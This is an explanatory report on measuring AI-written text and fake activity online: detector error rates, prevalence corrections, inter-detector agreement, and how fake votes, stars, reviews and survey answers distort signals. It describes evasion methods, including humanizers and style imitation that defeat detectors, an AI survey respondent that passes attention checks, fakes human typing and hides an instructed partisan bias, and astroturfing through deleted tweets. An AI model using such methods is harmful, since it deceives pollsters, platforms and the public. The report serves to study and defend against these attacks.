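Text from before late 2022 is a good test because hardly anyone then had a tool that could write it for them, so almost every flag is a mistake. It is also plentiful, and researchers can often take it from the same sites they are studying. They need a copy saved before late 2022, because an old page may have changed after it was published. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, left some supposedly pre-2022 web text out of their false positive test because it had AI-written summaries attached. Pew's baseline avoids this problem because Common Crawl saved the pages at the time.

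*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) applied the same check to nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, GPTZero labelled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram labelled at least one "AI" for 0.3%. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate per essay about tenfold. By 2025, GPTZero was flagging 56% of applicants on high-confidence "AI" labels alone, so an error of 0.8% hardly affects that total.

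Each applicant wrote at least five essays, so the detector had at least five chances to wrongly flag them. If mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of 0.16% per essay would be enough to produce a rate of 0.8% per applicant. The same rate would wrongly flag about 15% of accounts with 100 posts each, if one flagged post were enough to flag the account. A study that counts accounts therefore can't use the false positive rate for individual posts.

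Isley and colleagues also had to remove leftover headings, essay questions and formatting codes from the files. The cleaning changed the detector's classification of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Researchers who compare old and new text need to clean both the same way.

The baseline can't show how often a detector flags people who have started to write like chatbots since 2022, as the previous section described. Desai and colleagues found a related problem with news articles published after the release of the AI models they were testing as detectors. One of these models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had flagged only one of 9,687 reliably human texts, but it flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human. Those flags could be false positives or AI text that Pangram missed, and nobody can verify which.

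Bot researchers have no cutoff date like November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, because automated accounts were on Twitter throughout the years they studied it. An old sample of accounts therefore contains both bots and people. Researchers can use people whose identity is public, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser did with politicians, but politicians don't tweet like everyone else. The arguments over Botometer lasted so long partly because neither side had a large, representative set of accounts known to be human.

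### How much do detectors miss?

To measure sensitivity, researchers need text they know is AI-written, and they usually have to generate it themselves. The results of recent tests vary greatly with how they generate it.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews and résumés, with AI versions from four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detectors flagged few of the human passages as AI. Pangram flagged none, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older open-source detector flagged 95%. The commercial detectors differed more in how much AI text they missed. Originality.ai missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4 but only 3% of the text from Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero missed 3% or less of the text from each model. When the text was first run through a "humanizer", a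 program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories.

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. When a language model wrote from a short, plain prompt, the detectors missed at most two of 297 passages. When the model first saw five passages by one author and imitated that author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of the imitations.

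The most worrying test also used scientific writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new one from those. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23.

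| Test of Pangram | How researchers made the AI text | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Imitations of human passages in six everyday genres | 1–3% |
| Epoch AI, version 3.3.2 | Short, plain prompts | 0% |
| Epoch AI, version 3.3.2 | Imitations of a particular author | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, version 3.3.2 | Rewrites of scientific abstracts | 6.5–79.8% |
| Desai and colleagues, version 4.1 | Fully AI-written texts from public test collections | 3% |

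The three middle rows describe the same version of one product. Its sensitivity ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of writing. Version 4.1 may be better, but one of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, and the test collections were public, so developers could have trained on them. However, when the researchers checked 200 newer stories, the detectors' accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

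Researchers would need to know which models people use on the web or on Reddit, what they ask for and how much they edit the result to determine a detector's sensitivity there. Isley and colleagues write that they cannot meaningfully estimate how many AI essays they missed, because they don't know which applicants used AI. The problem is at least as bad for bots, since the known examples, such as those Trokhymovych and colleagues used, are mostly bots that gave themselves away.

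### Reporting a range

When the sensitivity is unknown, a researcher can report the range of answers that fits the evidence. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when estimates of how many infections the tests missed varied widely. Stoye assumed that the tests' sensitivity was between 70% and 95% and calculated the highest and lowest possible numbers of infections.

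For Pew's .com pages, the lower end of the range is 8.4% whatever the detector's sensitivity, because a detector can't catch more than 100% of AI text. The upper end depends on the lowest sensitivity the researcher considers plausible. At 60% sensitivity, the upper end is 14.1%. At 20%, roughly Pangram's result for Muse-Glimmer, it is nearly 44%, but most AI text on the web seems very unlikely to be that hard to detect. A fair summary is "at least 8%, and about 14% if the detector misses four AI pages in ten".

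The false positive rate can have a range too. If it is between 0.5% and 2%, and the sensitivity is between 60% and 100%, the AI share is between 7.5% and 14.9%. The share is lowest when both rates are at their highest, and highest when both are at their lowest.

Sampling error is small by comparison. Pew's 9.35% comes from 41,116 pages, so its margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling error matters more in small groups, such as .gov pages in early 2026, where Pew's figure of 0.76% was five pages out of 669.

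Researchers often measure these error rates on small samples as well. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and found no false positives. When a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. For 200 texts that is 1.5%, which is more than Pew's baseline. Desai and colleagues found no false positives from Pangram in 9,687 texts, which lowers the limit to about 0.03% for texts of that kind.

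A small test sample can make a corrected count very uncertain, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. Among 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

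Many published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the standard methods it considers treat these rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in them but performs poorly. One alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws both the main sample and the test sample thousands of times and records how much the corrected estimate varies.

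### Why agreement between detectors is weak evidence

Researchers often support a figure by showing that a second detector gives similar results. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through both the open detector and Pangram's commercial one, and Bestvater and colleagues report that the two agreed on 96% of the pages.

Two detectors that each flag only a few pages will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

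kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pew reports a kappa of 0.61, which implies that the two models would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance. That is consistent with each model flagging about 5.5% of pages. If both flagged the same number, each would have left unflagged more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

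Pew also chose its threshold of 0.2 so that the open model's results would closely match the commercial model's, which partly explains why the totals are similar. Both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two companies' detectors by running 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human through GPTZero. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, less than Pew's pair, but the kappa was higher, at 0.76, because chance agreement in an evenly split sample is only 50%. In a random sample of which Pangram flagged 5%, the same detectors would agree on about 97% of articles without being any more accurate.

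GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, but labelled as AI only 10 of those that Pangram had labelled as human. Either Pangram was mislabelling human articles or GPTZero was missing AI ones, and the comparison can't show which. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) deals with the same problem in medicine. Researchers who judge a test against another imperfect test can generally work out only a range for its error rates, and therefore for prevalence.

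A second detector from a different company is still worth using, and it has become cheap. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose language models now detect AI text about as well as Pangram, and that one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376 for Pangram. But detectors from different companies can make the same mistakes. All three in Epoch AI's test performed poorly on scientific writing, so all three could have labeled an AI-written paper as human.

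### Calibrating on the platform itself

Researchers can measure a detector's error rates on the platform they are studying instead of borrowing them. They draw a random sample of the platform's posts, establish who or what wrote each one, and compare these labels with the detector's. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) examines what researchers must assume when they apply such a calibration to later data.

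Suppose that in March a detector flags 10% of a forum's posts. Checks by hand show that AI wrote 80% of the flagged posts and 5% of the rest, so the AI share is 12.5%. In June the detector flags 20%. If the 80% and 5% still hold, the AI share has risen to 20%. If instead the detector's March sensitivity (64%) and false positive rate (2.3%) still hold, as the Rogan–Gladen correction assumes, the share has risen to 28.7%.

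For AI text, it usually makes more sense to assume that the sensitivity and false positive rate have stayed the same. As AI posts become more common, a larger share of the flagged posts will be AI, so the 80% should rise. But a new language model may change the sensitivity. Wu and Resnick show that the choice of assumption matters less when the detector is more accurate.

The sample must include posts that the detector did not flag, because only those can show what it misses. Checking enough of them takes a lot of work. If AI wrote 10% of posts and the detector caught 80% of those, only about 2% of the unflagged posts would be AI-written, so a researcher who checked 500 of them would find about 11.

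To estimate exposure share, the researcher needs error rates per view, since a detector may make more mistakes on popular posts than on obscure ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore take their test items from the same weighted sample of views that they use for their main estimate. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, a threshold that Pew's .com figure narrowly meets.

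Hand-labelling works well for questions a reader can answer, such as Wu and Resnick's example of whether a comment is toxic. Readers are much less reliable at recognising AI text. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays, the officers' AUC was only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's classifications because the true authors were unknown. A better test set would combine old posts from the same platform with new posts that researchers generate with several current models and edit as real users might.

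The calibration also has to be repeated as new models are released. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. For 18 of 20 new versions, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught over 99% for Meta's previous model. The detectors failed most where vocabulary had changed most, so comparing word frequencies may give an early warning.

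Such a failure can create a false trend. If AI wrote a steady 10% of pages and a detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the flagged share would drop from about 10% to 7%, and AI writing would seem to decline. Running more detectors can catch more AI text, but it also produces more false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, one for each model version, and counted a text as AI-written if any of them flagged it. They caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Vendor updates also create breaks in the trend data. Pangram, for example, retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after the researchers had finished testing it.

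### Checking a published percentage

1. **What is it a percentage of?** Look for the unit (accounts, posts or views), the definition of "synthetic" and anything the researchers left out, such as short posts.
2. **Is it a raw count?** If so, compare it with the false positive rate. A report of 2% from a detector with a 1% false positive rate may be about half mistakes.
3. **Where does the false positive rate come from?** It should come from the same platform, language and kind of text, and from the same threshold. For AI text, ask what the detector flagged before ChatGPT.
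4. **What did the sensitivity test use?** A high score on plain chatbot text says little about edited text, disguised bots or models released since the test.
5. **What does the margin of error cover?** If it covers only sampling error, recalculate the figure with a sensitivity of 60% and see how far it moves.
6. **If the figure is a trend, did the detector change?** The researchers should have used one version throughout and tested it on text from both the start and the end of the period.
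7. **Who confirmed it?** A second detector from the same company adds little, and a high rate of agreement means little without the kappa.

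## From share to distortion in votes, rankings, reviews and polls

How far a signal has moved depends on where the fake activity went, how close the contest was and how people reacted. Even a perfectly corrected percentage leaves these out. Suppose a photo on Plaza has 100 votes from people and a recipe has 110. If someone buys 20 fake votes for the photo, it leads by 120 to 110, even though only 8.7% of the 230 votes are fake.

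### Counting again without the fakes

To estimate distortion from the share of suspect activity, researchers identify that activity, remove it, recalculate the signal, and then estimate how real people reacted to the fakes. The recalculation, called a counterfactual recomputation, is simple subtraction for a vote total, but for a front page researchers also need the time of each vote and the platform's ranking formula, or a good approximation of it.

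The recalculated signal inherits the detector's errors:

| Votes the detector removes | Photo | Recipe | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 | Photo |
| All 20 fakes | 100 | 110 | Recipe |
| 8 of the 20 fakes | 112 | 110 | Photo |
| All 20 fakes and 12 real votes for the recipe | 100 | 98 | Photo |

A detector that wrongly flags real voters at the same low rate on both posts will rarely change their order. It does more harm if it wrongly flags mostly one post's voters, perhaps because many of the people who voted for the recipe have new accounts.

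Researchers can also apply the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section to each post's total, without deciding which votes are fake. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, the correction would, on average, give the recipe its true ten-vote lead. But with so few votes, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be about 14 votes, so the researchers couldn't be sure which post was ahead. If both posts had a hundred times as many votes of each kind, the lead would be 1,000 and the margin of error about 140.

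A recount also misses the induced part of the distortion, because that part consists of real votes. If 15 of the photo's 100 human voters saw it only because the fakes had put it on top, the photo would have had 85 votes without the fakes, not the recount's 100. This is the main weakness of recomputation, and a better detector would not fix it.

### Where a few fakes go furthest

Overturning a ten-vote lead takes eleven fake votes, whether 200 people voted or 200,000. Small communities are therefore easy targets. In a forum where popular posts get ten votes, a dozen fake votes may be enough to put a post at the top, yet they would hardly change the percentage of fake votes across the whole platform.

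Early votes also matter more when a ranking formula favours recent activity. Suppose a site ranks posts by votes per hour since publication. Ten fake votes in the first hour raise a post's score by ten at the end of that hour, but the same votes cast ten hours later raise it by only about one. An early lead also gives the post more time to collect real votes from people who see it at the top. The herding experiments in the next section test whether people copy the votes they see.

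For averages and percentages, such as star ratings and poll results, the direct distortion is

distortion = fake share × (average among fakes − average among real people)

If a product has 40 real reviews averaging 4.0 stars and the seller adds 20 five-star fakes, the fake share is one-third and the rating rises by 0.33 stars. The same 20 fakes would raise the rating of a product with 1,000 real reviews by only 0.02 stars. Fake answers that match the real ones on average do not directly distort the result, but they make the sample look larger than it is.

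Sellers of fake trends in Turkey exploited Twitter's preference for recent activity. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, studied the method partly by signing up a decoy account to a free-followers scheme that took over its users' logins. Hundreds of accounts, many belonging to real people, each posted one tweet at about the same time, containing the keyword the customer wanted to promote and a few random dictionary words. The operators deleted the tweets within minutes, but Twitter still counted them toward its trend list.

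The researchers searched a 1% sample of tweets for keywords that had at least four deleted tweets of this kind, or about 400 on the whole platform. In a test on hand-labelled trends, this rule produced no false positives and missed about 1% of the attacks. Using it, the researchers found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019.

Attacked trends made up 6.6% of the trends in Turkey's top 50 over the whole period. In the summer of 2019, when Elmas and colleagues recorded the rankings every five minutes, the daily average was 26.7% of trends that reached the top ten and 47.5% of those that reached the top five. Growth over time may explain part of the difference, but attackers also aimed for the top places because few users looked further down.

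Recomputing most of these trends is simple because they disappear once the attack is removed. Elmas and colleagues conclude that attacks created at least 90.6% of the attacked trends they could examine in detail. They needed a record of deleted tweets to establish this. In 70.6% of cases, the operators had deleted all their tweets before the keyword began to trend, so anyone who collected the surviving tweets a day later would have found no fakes to remove.

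The public reacted differently to each trend. An advertisement for a café trended, but only bots tweeted about it. A slogan for a candidate in the 2019 rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election also started with a bot attack, but popular users then adopted it and it reached a much wider audience. A third hashtag, which translates as "Syrians Get Out!", set off a public controversy. Removing the bots' tweets from the totals for the two political hashtags would still leave many tweets by real people, some of whom would presumably have tweeted about the election or refugees anyway, under another hashtag.

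### Measuring the reactions

One way to estimate how people react to fake activity is to check whether real activity rises in the months that follow. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) did this for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users can star a project, and many programmers look at the number of stars when they choose software.

The team's program, StarScout, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that had ten or more projects in common, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within the same 30 days. StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars.

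Fake accounts also star well-known projects as camouflage, so a project with some fake stars may not have bought any. He et al. therefore counted a project as having a fake-star campaign only if more than 10% of all its stars were fake and, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars and more fake stars than real ones. That left 18,617 projects with 3.81 million fake stars.

The researchers report that fakes never exceeded 1% of GitHub's stars in any month. That seems slightly too low, since the 3.81 million fakes are about 1.2% of all stars. Yet in July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Removing the fakes would probably push many of these projects below 50, which would shorten the list of popular projects as well as lower their star counts. One project with hidden code for stealing cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109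 of them suspect.

The evidence for StarScout's accuracy is good but indirect. StarScout found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, about 90% of the campaign projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The difference strongly suggests that something was wrong with most of them, but GitHub may have removed many for containing malware or pirated software, whether or not their stars were fake.

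To estimate the reactions, He and colleagues fitted a model in which a project's new real stars depend on the real and fake stars it gained earlier. In simplified form, it is

log(real stars this month) = 0.36 × log(real stars last month) + 0.07 × log(fake stars last month) + other terms

The other terms account for earlier months and lasting differences between projects. In this model, doubling last month's fake stars is associated with about 5% more real stars this month, while doubling last month's real stars is associated with about 29% more. After two months, the association with fake stars becomes slightly negative. The researchers suggest that users eventually notice that a project has little to offer besides its stars.

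He and colleagues warn that the model doesn't prove cause and effect, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and produce software that few people want. The model also counts every fake star that StarScout missed as real, so some of the 5% could come from detection errors. If a seller delivered an order partly in March and partly in April, and StarScout caught only the March stars, the April ones would look like real stars attracted by the March ones.

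Few of the campaigns seem to have reached a large audience. Only 78 of the projects appeared on GitHub's Trending page, though the available records cover just five programming languages.

A sudden change in a platform's rules can give better evidence of cause and effect. Sellers who buy reviews may also cut prices or advertise more in the same weeks, so a rise in sales doesn't show that the reviews worked. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio dealt with this problem on Amazon. They found products whose sellers were buying reviews in private Facebook groups, then tracked the products' ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales ranks.

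Average ratings and review counts rose significantly after sellers bought reviews, but only for a short time. *The Market for Fake Reviews*, the full study, used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy, whose timing the sellers had not chosen, and found that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

Fake reviews can therefore also distort the product's sales rank by prompting real purchases. If Amazon later deletes the reviews, those purchases will still have counted toward the rank. Some buyers will also have written honest reviews, which remain on the page and may be more or less favorable than the product's earlier ones.

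### When most uploads get little attention

Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But those tracks get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent.

If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.3% of all streams. This figure is rough because 85% is a maximum and comes from the previous year. If half of the AI streams were fraudulent, genuine plays would make up 1% of all streams.

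The distortion is also much larger for individual tracks than for the service as a whole. An AI track with 1,000 plays, 850 of them fraudulent, would have 150 left if the fraudulent plays were removed, while removing all fraudulent plays of AI tracks would lower Deezer's total by less than 2%. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalty payments, but it relies on its own software to identify both AI tracks and fraud.

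AI tracks get a low share of streams partly because new tracks compete with decades of older music, and partly because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. The share could therefore be higher than 1–3% on a service that recommends AI tracks like any others.

A small share of streams can still be spread over many listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. The two percentages probably describe different groups of people. The 57% is compatible with a low share of streams, since a person with one AI track in a playlist of 300 songs would be counted.

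### How few answers can flip a poll

Many opinion polls now recruit people who sign up online to answer questions for small rewards. Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI program could pass as one of these people in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and won a prize from the journal, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

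Westwood's program gave a language model an invented age, education, income, party and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, simulated human mouse movements and typed with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. With an instruction to favour Republicans, it chose the Republican candidate for president in 97.3% of trials, compared with 38.3% without the instruction. It still reported a normal mix of party loyalties, which would make the bias harder to notice.

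Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many such answers would change the leader. It would take between 10 and 52, or 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. The numbers are small because the leads were small. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fake answers for the other side would reverse it if all answers had equal weight.

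This calculation assumes that the fake respondents get into the sample. Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts that the polling company then selects, and that polls which choose telephone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he tested something much easier than a real attack, because his program was given links to surveys and did not have to build an account history or pass the identity and device checks that survey companies run over many months. They also object that he withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), a reply from a company that sells surveys, argues that solutions are available.

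Two later studies looked for AI respondents on real platforms. In a study funded by Prolific, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed not to come from a human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The share was about 16% on a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were worse than those of real chatbots, so the researchers attributed them to older, simpler bots. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could test its detector.

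The second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. It combined five tests, including checks of typing patterns and hidden instructions that only a program would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, and Prolific's rate was not significantly higher.

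Failing a test doesn't show how much a respondent distorted the results. A program that fills in surveys for money has no obvious reason to favour a candidate. However, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on one question, which asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people who answered in person. Without the flagged answers, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But AI users have an unusually direct interest in that question, so the effect on a typical political question may be much smaller.

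One program escaped detection every time, after its designer had studied the tests and practised on them. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider such programs unlikely to be common. That reasoning applies to people who take surveys for money. Someone who wants to influence a poll would pay about $324 for 52 answers at that price, plus the cost of getting the accounts.

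### Removing bad answers from a real poll

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, shows how much a recount can depend on the method used to detect bogus respondents. These are people or programs that rush through surveys for the reward without answering truthfully. Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults online just after the 2024 election. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, so most of the bogus respondents were probably people or simple bots.

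Mercer tried three ways of removing them. Trap questions caught people who claimed something almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station, as 10% did. A commercial screening system checked for careless answers and suspicious devices. The third method kept only people whose names and addresses matched a record in a national voter database.

| Method | Respondents removed | Presidential vote |
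|---|---|---|
| No screening | None | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | Harris ahead by 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 48% | Harris ahead by 6 points |
| Match with voter records | 64% | Harris ahead by 7 points |

Trump had won by about 50% to 48%, so every method moved the poll further from the result. Mercer explains this as two errors that had been cancelling out. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, while the bogus ones tended to claim they had voted for Trump, apparently because he had won. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents with similarly suspicious answers favoured Biden, who had won that election.

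A recount estimates what the poll would have shown without the bogus answers. That estimate may still be wrong if the remaining sample is unrepresentative, but this doesn't mean that Pew should have kept them. The three methods also give different estimates of the distortion, and at least one of them is unreliable, because matching with voter records mostly removed genuine people, such as those who preferred not to give their names.

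Mercer found this partly by counting the people who answered "yes" to almost everything. Before screening, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions that played no part in the screening, which almost no truthful person would do. The share fell to 1% after the trap questions and 2% after the commercial screening, but rose to 12% after the match with voter records. But trap questions would probably not catch AI respondents like Westwood's, because his program's answers never included a claim to have done something impossible.

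## How false signals mislead people who learn from one another

Induced distortion, the change in what real people do, depends on how much they rely on one another's choices. Economists have modelled that reliance since the early 1990s. Other researchers have tested it by showing people rigged votes, rigged download charts and, more recently, groups of AI agents.

### Why copying others is often rational

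Other people often know something useful, such as how good a restaurant's food is, but copying them can lead to mistakes. In their review of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention patients who refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models in which sensible copying leads a crowd to the wrong choice. In the simplest version, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new app. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability *q*, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints.

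Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt the app. Carol should then adopt it too, even if her own hint is negative, because Ann's hint was positive and Bob's probably was. Nobody can infer Carol's hint from her choice, so the next person is in the same position as Carol and also adopts the app, as does everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which people have good reason to ignore their own hints. If Ann and Bob make different choices, these cancel out and Carol follows her own hint, as Ann did.

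If *q* is 0.6, the first two people both choose correctly 48% of the time, both choose wrongly 28% of the time and split 24% of the time. A split restarts the process, so the crowd ends up in a wrong cascade with probability 28/(48 + 28), or about 37%. A crowd of a million therefore does hardly any better than one person alone, who would be wrong 40% of the time, even though the crowd's combined hints would almost certainly reveal the right answer.

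Now suppose Ann's choice is a fake vote for the wrong answer and nobody suspects it. Bob copies it whenever his hint is wrong and half the time when his hint is right, so he copies it 70% of the time. If he does, a wrong cascade starts. One can also form later if he doesn't, so the total probability of a wrong cascade rises from 37% to 81%. Two fake votes at the start make a wrong cascade certain.

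Cascades are also fragile, because Carol's evidence only slightly favours following the crowd. A little new public information, such as a review by someone she trusts, could change her mind and everyone else's. The result depends on people seeing choices without the reasons behind them. If everyone could see all the hints, the crowd would eventually settle on the right answer.

### How many fakes it takes to reverse a majority

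Many readers never see the order in which votes arrived. They see only which answer is ahead. Suppose that real people answer independently, each is right with probability *q*, and a share *b* of all voices are fakes that support the wrong answer. The right answer then gets a share (1 − *b*)*q* of the total. With many voices, the visible majority is wrong when that share is below half, which means

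*b* > (*q* − ½) / *q*

The harder the question, the fewer fakes it takes:

| Chance that a real person is right | Share of fakes that reverses the majority | Guesses that work if the true share is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 18–22% |
| 55% | 9% | 12–28% |
| 60% | 17% | 4–36% |
| 75% | 33% | 0–60% |
| 90% | 44% | 0–84% |

The last column is for a reader who knows which answer the fakes support and tries to correct for them. If she thinks a share *g* of the voices are fake, she should believe that answer only if it gets more than (1 + *g*)/2 of the total, because the fakes supply *g* and an even split among real people would add (1 − *g*)/2.

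Suppose *q* is 0.6 and 20% of voices are fake. The answer the fakes support gets 52% of all voices if it is wrong and 68% if it is right. A reader who correctly guesses that 20% are fake requires 60% support before accepting the answer, so she reaches the right conclusion either way. A reader who assumes there are no fakes requires only 50%, so she accepts the answer even when it is wrong. A reader who guesses that 40% are fake requires 70%, so she rejects the answer even when most real people correctly support it.

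A rough estimate of the share of fakes is therefore good enough for fairly easy questions, but not for hard ones. If 20% of the voices in a discussion were fake, a reader who trusted an estimate of 5% would still reach the right conclusion when *q* is 0.6, but not when it is 0.55. The estimate also has to be for that discussion, not the whole site.

### When people misjudge one another

In *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, Poojary and Berry (2020) added fake agents to the cascade model. Shoppers see whether earlier shoppers bought a product, but some recorded purchases are fake. Shoppers know how common fakes are but not which purchases are fake. They give a purchase less weight than a refusal, since only purchases can be fake.

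The table shows how often a bad product sets off a cascade of purchases when each shopper's hint is right 70% of the time. The middle column follows from Poojary and Berry's formulas. The last column uses the same set-up but with shoppers who suspect nothing and stay in a cascade once it begins.

| Share of shoppers who are fake | Shoppers know the share | Shoppers suspect nothing |
|---|---|---|
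| None | 16% | 16% |
| Almost none | 14% | 16% |
| Just under 31% | 37% | 54% |
| Just over 31% | 21% | 54% |

Knowing the share of fakes protects shoppers, and adding slightly more fakes can backfire on the seller. When the share rises from just under 31% to just over it, the number of purchases in a row needed to start a cascade from an even position goes from two to three. This sudden change probably wouldn't occur in a real market, because it depends on every shopper's hint being equally strong.

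Suspicion also hurts honest sellers. When shoppers know that there are a few fakes, a good product's chance of setting off a cascade falls from 84% to 75%. This is because even a few fakes make a refusal count for slightly more than a purchase, when the two would otherwise cancel out exactly.

People may also misjudge how others reached their opinions. Suppose ten commenters agree, but eight of them copied the first two. If each independent opinion is right 60% of the time, the two original opinions justify about 69% confidence in the answer. A reader who mistakes the comments for ten independent opinions will be 98% confident. According to *Learning about informativeness* (2024), Bohren (2016) modelled people who overlook this kind of correlation and found that the outcome depends on how badly they misjudge it.

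In a model by Bohren and Hauser (2021), learning survives small errors, but in one by Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), even a slight mistake about other people's preferences or types can make it break down. Misjudging how many of those people are fake is a mistake of this general kind. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) attributes the different results to how learning works in the two models. Frick, Iijima and Ishii use a repeated-action model, in which people keep acting and observing others.

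Repetition can magnify a small error, as a rough calculation much simpler than either model shows. Suppose everyone slightly underestimates the share of fakes, so that each round of reading and posting raises their estimate of support for a policy by one percentage point. After 30 rounds, the estimate is 30 points too high. If people also gave fresh, unbiased evidence 10% of the weight in each round, the error would level off at 9 points. So a small error does more harm when people mostly repeat one another than when they keep checking the facts themselves.

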